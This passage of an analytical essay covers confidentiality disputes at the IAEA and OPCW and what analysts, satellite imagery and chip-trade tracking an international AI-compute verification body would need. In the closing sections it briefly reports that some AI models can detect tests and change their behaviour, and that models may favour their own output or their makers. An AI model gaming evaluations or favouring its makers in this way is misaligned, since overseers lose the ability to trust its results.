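None of these documents shows an inspector giving Israel a scientist's name. Some names were already public, since the UN Security Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi on a sanctions list in 2007. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi in June 2025. This does not rule out a leak of other names, but Israel could also have learned those from its own spies or from Iran's nuclear archive. The IAEA does not appear to have answered this claim in public.

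In September 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry broadcast private photographs of Grossi with his family, which it said came from Israeli intelligence. Iran International reported that the ministry presented them as proof that Israel spies "on everyone". If the photographs did come from Israel, they suggest that Israel spied on Grossi, which weakens the claim that he was a willing partner.

Iran has also obtained confidential IAEA documents. In June 2025 Grossi called the acquisition "bad", according to a headline cited in the encyclopedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*.

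### The pages from Fordow

Iran's best-documented complaint concerns an inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025. Afterwards, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire, which described part of the interior, to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the plant. By the IAEA's account this was an oversight, and the agency returned the pages on 26 May, wrote to Iran the next day and expressed regret. In August Iran called the inspectors' conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

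The agency considers that unjustified. It says the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that nobody breached confidentiality. Inspectors were entitled to read the pages, but outsiders cannot check who else saw them during the 12 days. Iran had reason to be alarmed when the United States bombed Fordow less than a month after Iran got the pages back. But no evidence connects the pages to the attack, and American intelligence had been studying the plant since before 2009, when Washington revealed its existence.

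### The law of 2 July 2025

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA on 25 June 2025, the day after the attacks ended. According to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*, 221 of the 223 members present voted in favour, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into effect on 2 July. The law bars inspectors until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that the country's nuclear sites and activities are secure, according to Press TV's *Iran president mandates end of cooperation with IAEA over political resolution* (2025). Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* also lists the safety of scientists and respect for Iran's right to enrich uranium as conditions.

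None of these conditions requires the agency to change how it handles information, so stricter confidentiality rules would not have satisfied the law. The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reported that the agency first said only that it was awaiting official information. On 15 August Grossi told Iran that it could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He had the stronger legal case, because a state cannot use its own laws to excuse not carrying out a treaty.

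Iranian officials also accused Grossi of complicity through silence. In a 2025 letter to Grossi, Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, argued that failing to condemn Israel could amount to consent. On the first day of the attacks, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but did not condemn Israel by name. The complaint may be politically fair, but it is not evidence of spying.

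### Threats and further claims in 2026

In June 2025 the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy, and Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats against him. On 21 November 2026 Mohammad Reza Naghdi, an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, said that Grossi would get "what he deserves". Naghdi also called Grossi, who is Argentine, an Israeli, according to eju.tv's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026). Argentina's government condemned the remarks and asked Iran to stop threatening Grossi and his staff, according to El Día's *Irán amenazó a Grossi y Argentina respondió* (2026).

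Earlier that month, Eslami had told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies. Neither Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* (2026) nor Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) mentions any evidence for this, and the IAEA did not immediately respond.

### Leaks of reports to the Board

On 15 November 2026 Iran's foreign ministry complained that IAEA reports kept reaching Western media before their official release. It blamed American and European pressure and called the leaks an intentional flaw in the agency's management, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

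Confidential IAEA reports do leak to the press. The Associated Press saw the report of 13 November on the day the agency sent it to member states, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). According to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, AFP saw another in June before the Board discussed it, and Iran's deputy foreign minister called that report a "tool of political pressure".

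But the reports go to about 180 member states, including Iran, and a diplomat from any of them could show one to a journalist. A leak therefore does not show that the secretariat was responsible, much less that inspectors are giving raw data to spies. The reports also stay secret only briefly. The one dated 3 September 2025, for example, became public eight days later. A state should expect anything the secretariat tells the Board about it to become public soon.

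### The rules at the IAEA and the OPCW

The model safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA to share what it learns through safeguards with any state, organisation or person. The exceptions are the Board and staff who need the information for their work, and they may be given only what the agency's task requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
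| Access to files | Staff who need the information for safeguards work | Staff who need it, after the OPCW gives the state 30 days' notice of their clearance |
| Classification | Internal security markings | Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, depending on the harm that disclosure would cause |
| Former staff | The duty of confidentiality continues | Secrecy agreements last five years after employment ends |
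| Unwanted inspectors | A state can object at any time | A state can object, but not once it has notice of that inspector's visit |
| Penalties | Discipline, including dismissal | Discipline, and the Director-General may waive immunity in serious cases |
| Disputes with a state | The Board can consider them | A special commission can consider them |

A state can refuse inspectors without proving anything against them, which gives it some protection from suspected spies. It can also use this right to remove inspectors who know its plants too well. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors at once, and Grossi protested that this seriously hampered the IAEA's work. The model agreement lets the Board act if repeated refusals would impede inspections. The OPCW's notice rule prevents a state from delaying a particular inspection by rejecting the team at the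 last minute.

The penalties for leaking confidential information are weaker than those available to national intelligence services. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has a criminal court, so both depend on states to prosecute, and a government that had recruited the leaker would be unlikely to do so. Dismissal has little effect on someone who has already left. The OPCW's rules did not prevent the leak of inspectors' documents on Douma.

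The OPCW's attribution team adds technical protection by keeping its files on an isolated, or air-gapped, network, which blocks hackers who try to get in over the internet or a wireless network. The network also keeps an audit trail of what users do. This can help investigators narrow down who leaked a file, but neither measure would stop an authorised analyst from memorising a name.

### The attempt to hack the OPCW in 2018

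On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Netherlands put them on a plane to Moscow the same day. The Dutch defence ministry announced this in October, saying the officers had parked a hired car at the neighbouring hotel with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. Russia said their trip had been routine.

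The OPCW had just confirmed which nerve agent was used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and it was about to investigate Douma. Russia had a strong interest in both cases. A successful attack could have exposed laboratory results and, in the Douma case, the identities of witnesses still living under the government they were accusing. The secretariat could have lost secrets even if all its staff were loyal, and a state whose information later turned up abroad might have blamed the inspectors.

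### Can information flow only one way?

Blix responded to the UNSCOM affair with a rule that governments could give his inspectors intelligence but would get nothing in return. "We are not in the intelligence-trading business," he said when he explained the rule in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today. One specialist would receive all the intelligence and judge it critically. Only that specialist and Blix would have the right to see it, and nobody could use it in an inspection unless the supplier agreed.

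The rule would probably have limited the first American operation, in which UNSCOM and Washington shared the same intercepts. It would not have stopped the second, because UNSCOM did not know about the hidden antennas. To prevent an operation like the second, an inspectorate needs its own engineers, or engineers from several countries, to take donated equipment apart before using it.

Even Blix did not apply the rule strictly. In the same interview he accepted that inspectors might have to tell governments what interested them. Ten years later he told the Iraq Inquiry that "the traffic is one way", but also that inspectors had probably told suppliers whether their tips had been right.

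Such an answer can be valuable to an intelligence service. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one of its sources is reliable. A reliable source's tips are right 80 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one's 10 per cent. If inspectors confirm a tip, the chance that the source is reliable becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

If they show that the tip was wrong, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. Russia's complaint in 2014 that intelligence services could use the IAEA to check their leads was therefore well founded. The agency cannot entirely prevent this kind of checking while it reports to its members. For example, once the agency reported uranium at Turquzabad, Israel could learn that its tip about the site had been right.

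The Institute for Science and International Security considers this feedback an advantage. In an undated commentary on Iraq, it argued that governments would improve their intelligence if they learned which tips were wrong, and would share more if they saw inspectors using it properly. It wanted a controlled exchange in both directions, limited to the inspectors' mandate. This is a good argument for telling a government when its source is unreliable, since inspectors otherwise waste visits on bad tips. But confirming a tip could help the government choose a target if it may bomb the country being inspected.

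Inspectors also reveal information when they ask questions. If they ask a government for pictures of one warehouse, the government learns which warehouse they suspect. They can ask for pictures of the whole district instead, or they can buy pictures, though the order still shows the satellite company where they are looking. Questioning the accused state carries a different risk, because the state may clear a site before inspectors arrive. The agency has to accept some of that risk, since it cannot resolve a discrepancy without asking about it.

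A more realistic rule would forbid private deals rather than all replies. The secretariat could report its findings to every member at once through the Board, and keep a written record of each question it puts to an intelligence service. The rule would still need exceptions for some practical enquiries. When inspectors in Iraq found equipment with both civilian and weapons uses, they routinely asked the supplier country for more information. This revealed to that country where its equipment had gone, but the inspectors would otherwise have struggled to trace how Iraq had bought it.

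## What analysts an AI verification body would need

No international organisation checks compliance with an agreement on AI. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Researchers had already published plans for such oversight. These plans describe chips, sensors and treaty articles in detail but give less detail about the analysts who would interpret the information, which is where the experience of the IAEA and the OPCW is most useful.

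### What the proposals would check

Most proposals focus on computing power, because it is easier to measure than what an AI model can do. Companies train their most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and often measure the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance.

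The fullest draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their main rules are:

- nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of mid-2025;
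- a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
- any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility;
- states must restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks. Its divisions would include one to track chips, one to check how operators use them, and one, called Information Consolidation, to receive intelligence and other reports.

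In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how states could check compliance with rules on AI, but leave open what those rules should be. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators had described their declared computing accurately and that no large-scale undeclared computing was taking place elsewhere. These two main tasks resemble the IAEA's checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete.

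For these tasks they propose six methods: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The first three still need a lot of research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

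Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as supplements, because a state could evade them even if analysts did their jobs well. But the attempt to evade them might expose the state. For example, a government could build a data centre under water, but few companies know how to do that, and someone at one of them might reveal the project.

Other plans rely more on records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of chips, a history of who has held each one, supply-chain audits and reviews of computer logs.

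### Who would supply the intelligence

Scher and colleagues decided against giving their technical body an intelligence service. They write that such a service would be unprecedented and that governments would have strong reasons to watch each other's AI projects anyway. Under their proposal, states would use their own satellites and intercepts, promise not to interfere with each other's, and choose what to share with the body.

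The draft would make the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council. The Council could approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. At the OPCW, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of its own Executive Council vote to stop it.

The technical body would also have to give both countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered. This is the opposite of Blix's rule that governments could give his inspectors intelligence but would get nothing back. A European government with an informant in a Chinese data centre would hesitate to report what it knew, because the report would go to Beijing. The draft includes a promise to protect whistleblowers' identities, but that would be hard to keep if the body had to share everything unfiltered.

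Baker and colleagues think states may trust an independent organisation more than a rival government, but that the organisation would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major power. The body would need its own analysts to judge any intelligence it received, whoever supplied it. American and Chinese agencies would each have a motive to accuse the other side, and the IAEA's long dispute with Iran shows how hard it is to settle an argument over documents whose source has an interest in the outcome.

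### What is visible from outside

Construction is the easiest thing to follow. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can watch workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up steel and add a roof. Images of the foundations may also show how the operator plans to arrange its equipment, which can help analysts estimate capacity. Once the roof is on, only archived images can show this layout, so a body that began watching late would have missed it.

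The report compares images of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with announcements by the company building it. In October 2024 the company said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In an image from August 2025, part of the main building was still bare foundation. By then the company had changed its completion date for the first phase to December 2026.

A finished data centre has three features that together distinguish it from a warehouse:

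- cooling equipment, usually rows of units with large fans on top;
- backup generators, which look like long boxes lined up beside the building;
- an electrical substation, though in some countries this is indoors.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents a public database from the research group Epoch AI, points out that large cooling units are hard to hide. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove.

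Sometimes an image is enough to show that a company has broken a rule. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15. It began removing the extra turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The images were enough because the permit specified a number and the turbines stood outdoors, where they could be counted from above. The negotiators of an AI agreement could make analysts' work easier by writing some of its limits as numbers of objects that are visible from above.

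Trade records can help find chips that no image would show. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales records should identify the buyers of most of them, but smugglers falsify the later records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that hid their destination. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. If one buyer had connected them all, the chips could have passed the draft treaty's training limit in less than three days.

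Hiring is a weaker sign of a secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. A secret project of that size would have to recruit hundreds of specialists, whose colleagues might notice that they had changed jobs or stopped publishing. But AI is taking over more of the engineering, so future projects may need fewer people.

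### How accurate the estimates are

The best public test of this kind of analysis is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The group's analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in an image, count the units and measure the fans. They estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculate the power available to the computers, known as IT power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

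The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Most comparisons were less exact. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. The group had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it might do worse on new sites. More broadly, Epoch AI found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

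That is good enough to tell a large data centre from a small one, but not to rule out a large number of hidden chips. Suppose analysts estimate IT power at 100 megawatts. An H100 uses 700 watts, or might use about 1,200 with the equipment around it. The best estimate is then about 82,000 chips, but the real number could easily be anywhere from 59,000 to 115,000. A state could put 10,000 undeclared chips in a declared building without an outside analyst noticing.

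Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings cause the opposite problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

All these figures describe sites that the analysts already knew about. Epoch AI finds most of them through company announcements, news reports and other databases. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. This estimate does not show how many hidden sites an inspectorate would find, because most of the companies were not trying to hide their sites and Epoch AI concentrates on the largest ones.

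China is a harder test because analysts have fewer public records to work from. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The estimate combines satellite images and the cooling model with Huawei's statements and data on which chips were available. In a dispute over compliance, analysts could not assume that those statements were true.

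### What outside analysts would miss

Nobody can tell from a picture of a data centre whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Analysts often do not know whose work the chips are doing either, because AI companies rent computing power under secret contracts. In 2026 a company launched a thermal satellite with 3.5-metre pixels, which may help to show whether a data centre is running but would not show what it is computing.

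Small clusters are the other main gap. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to international inspectors looking for clusters of different sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
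| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No use listed | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No use listed | No use listed | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | No use listed | No use listed | Very useful |

The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than tests, but they still show a serious problem with the draft's limit. A thousand chips could reach that limit in 12 days while drawing less than two megawatts, including cooling, which is no more than many ordinary factories use. A hundred chips could reach it in four months, in a building that analysts would have no reason to photograph.

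A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at this, and think whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip would work better against it than images. A state could instead disguise a large site as a factory that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a data centre.

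### The posts

The IAEA and the OPCW have already done versions of most of the work that an AI body would need:

| Post | Task | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | Follow known data centres, look for hidden ones and compare both with declarations | The IAEA's imagery unit, which began work in 2002 |
| Power engineer | Estimate computing capacity from cooling, generators and power lines | The IAEA's calculation that the pumps at Dair Alzour could cool a reactor |
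| Chip-trade analyst | Trace chips from factory to user and look for false buyers | The IAEA's study of procurement records and trade data |
| Technical-literature analyst | Notice new training methods, and changes in who is hiring and publishing | The IAEA's open-source section |
| AI evaluator | Test declared models and check records of how developers trained them | The laboratories that analyse samples for both organisations |
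| Source authenticator | Check whether documents, images and tips are genuine and independent | The IAEA's tests of the "alleged studies" on Iran, and the OPCW's geolocation work |
| Information-security specialist | Protect company secrets, state secrets and informants' names | The isolated network of the OPCW's attribution team |
| Lawyer | Advise what access the agreement allows and what would count as a breach | The IAEA's grounds for its special inspection request to North Korea |
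| Reviewer of dissent | Record staff objections and get them tested before publication | Inspectors' right to record differing observations under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The Fairwater mistake shows why the body should have power engineers as well as imagery analysts. The analysts had counted visible equipment and put it into the wrong model. An engineer who had worked with both kinds of cooling would have had a good chance of catching the error before publication. In a dispute between governments, a false report of a 1.5-gigawatt data centre could do real damage.

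The technical-literature analysts would have to track how quickly a limit on training was weakening, which happens whenever someone finds a method that produces an equally capable model with less computing. The IAEA's analysts have no equivalent task, because physics does not change and the agency can use the same figure for a bomb's worth of uranium for decades. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the training limits regularly, and the panel would need the analysts' reports to do so.

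The person who reviews dissent should not report to the manager of the investigation. A permanent reviewer with authority to send disputed calculations to outside specialists could have dealt with Henderson's objections about Douma before the OPCW published its report.

### How many analysts

Two calculations with invented numbers give some idea of the workload. Suppose first that the body follows 700 known sites and an analyst spends four hours on each one every month. If an analyst has 1,600 working hours a year, the body needs:

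(700 sites × 12 months × 4 hours) ÷ 1,600 hours = 21 analysts

The number of sites is a guess, but not an unreasonably high one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a database of more than 500 AI computing clusters and supercomputers.

Four hours is enough to compare a new image with the last one and write a short note, but not to study a site thoroughly. Under Andersson's plan of 2000 for the IAEA, four experts would have produced three dossiers a week, which is about 41 hours of work per dossier. At that rate, producing one dossier a year on each of the 700 sites would take another 18 analysts. Giving every monthly review a second reader would require as many as 21 more.

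The body would also need 8,400 images a year, nearly five times as many as the IAEA acquired in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, the images would cost $8.4 million a year. Analysts could save money by checking free European images first and ordering high-resolution ones only when those showed a change. Like the IAEA, the body would want suppliers licensed by several countries.

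Searching for hidden sites is a different problem. Suppose a country has 10,000 large buildings, five of which secretly contain data centres. Analysts or software can spot 90 per cent of the hidden data centres, but also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the other buildings:

- real sites flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5;
- ordinary buildings flagged: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200;
- total: about 204 flags, of which four or five are real.

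The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need more than ten years to visit every flagged building. Nearly all the visits would find nothing, which would also use up a lot of goodwill.

A second source of information would make the search far more practical. Suppose chip-trade analysts check the 204 buildings with the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent of the first group's. They would keep about four of the real sites and four of the ordinary buildings. Inspectors could then visit all eight within a year and expect to find a data centre in half of them. In practice the result would be worse, because a state that disguised a building well would probably falsify the shipping papers too. Even so, the benefit of a second source is a strong reason to fund several kinds of analyst instead of a larger imagery team.

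### Permanent staff or hired experts

An AI body would need both permanent analysts, like the IAEA's, and experts on contract, like those the OPCW's attribution team hired for Kafr Zeita.

Imagery and chip-trade analysts should be permanent staff, because they get better as they learn what normal activity looks like at particular sites and companies. Source authenticators and information-security specialists should also be permanent, because they would handle the body's most sensitive material, and every short contract would add another person who knew an informant's name.

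The right contract length is harder to choose for AI evaluators. Methods change so quickly that someone who left a leading laboratory five years ago might not understand its latest systems. Short contracts would bring in current knowledge, but they would also bring in people with friends, shares and future jobs at the companies they were checking. Few other people have the expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers in total, and think a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced work.

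A sensible compromise would be a small permanent group that designs the tests, owns the equipment and writes the findings, with specialists hired for particular questions. The body could bar specialists from assessing their recent employers and make them wait before returning to those employers. Unlike the OPCW in its Kafr Zeita report, it should also publish the specialists' names and interests, unless this would put them in danger. Power engineers could be hired this way too, since the body may need an expert on an unusual cooling system for only a few weeks.

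### How much of the work AI could do

Software can already help with some of this work. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe intelligence agencies that use pattern recognition to find illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping data. But they think automatic detection in satellite images remains difficult when a state is hiding something. The Federation of American Scientists describes automatic detection of data centres as still mainly an idea, partly because other industrial buildings look similar to them.

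Analysts at Epoch AI already use AI to look for company statements and search local permit databases, though they sometimes have to read the documents themselves to get the exact information they need.

An AI body could also try giving models part of the routine monthly review. If they cut an analyst's time per site from four hours to one, the 700 known sites would need about five analysts instead of 21. The time saved should go to harder work, such as checking flagged buildings. A person should still judge any case where a government may be hiding something. Models can also favour their own output, so a second model should not be the only check on the first.

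An AI verification body would also face a conflict of interest that the IAEA does not face with its instruments. The companies that make the best models also own or rent many of the data centres that the body would inspect. An analyst who uploaded a suspect site's coordinates to a commercial model might alert the company under suspicion. The body would need models that it could run on its own isolated computers, as the IAEA does with its chatbot, even if these were somewhat less capable. It should also test them for bias in favour of their makers.

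Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine a company's code and data and report only the result, after which someone could wipe their memory. This advantage over human inspectors would make inspections easier for companies to accept if both sides trusted the auditor and the computer it ran on, but the technology to guarantee that is not ready.

Institutions may adopt new tools more slowly than the technology develops. Allison and Herzog write that promising tools can go unused for years because of concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy, testing requirements or bureaucracy, and that detection has usually improved suddenly, after a crisis. The IAEA reformed its safeguards only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. An AI verification body could save time by agreeing at the start how to test new software and who can approve it.

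### Whether AI leaves enough physical evidence

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the IAEA is a poor template for AI verification. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they do not need to be as capable as whoever built the plant. An AI model's capabilities have no physical equivalent. Evaluators can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they cannot prove that it is unable to just because it fails a test. Some models can also detect tests and change their behaviour.

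Belfield (2024) replies to this kind of objection in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Training the most advanced models takes huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors could therefore count chips and data centres, even if they could not measure intelligence.

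This is a good answer for the largest projects, and Epoch AI's results support it. It is much weaker for a project of 1,000 chips. Belfield accepts that the plan would make less sense if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing or across scattered sites. A treaty with a lower limit would have to rely more on trade records and informants.

Rost's comparison also understates how hard nuclear inspection is. The IAEA has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium and of one of the country's enrichment plants. Chips in a tunnel are no easier to see, but they need constant power and cooling while they run.

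After the work stops, however, nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors. At Turquzabad they found uranium particles months after the containers had gone. If a state removed the chips from a secret data centre and erased its records, swipe samples from the floor would not show what it had trained there. The finished model would fit on a few storage drives. An AI body would have to find a violation while it was happening, or depend on someone who had kept a copy of the evidence.

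The objection is strongest if an agreement asks the body to certify that a model is safe. No analyst in the table could do that with confidence. The body could more reliably report how many chips it had counted, which training runs it had checked, and which tests it had run on a model, along with the results. The governments on its council would then decide whether that was enough.
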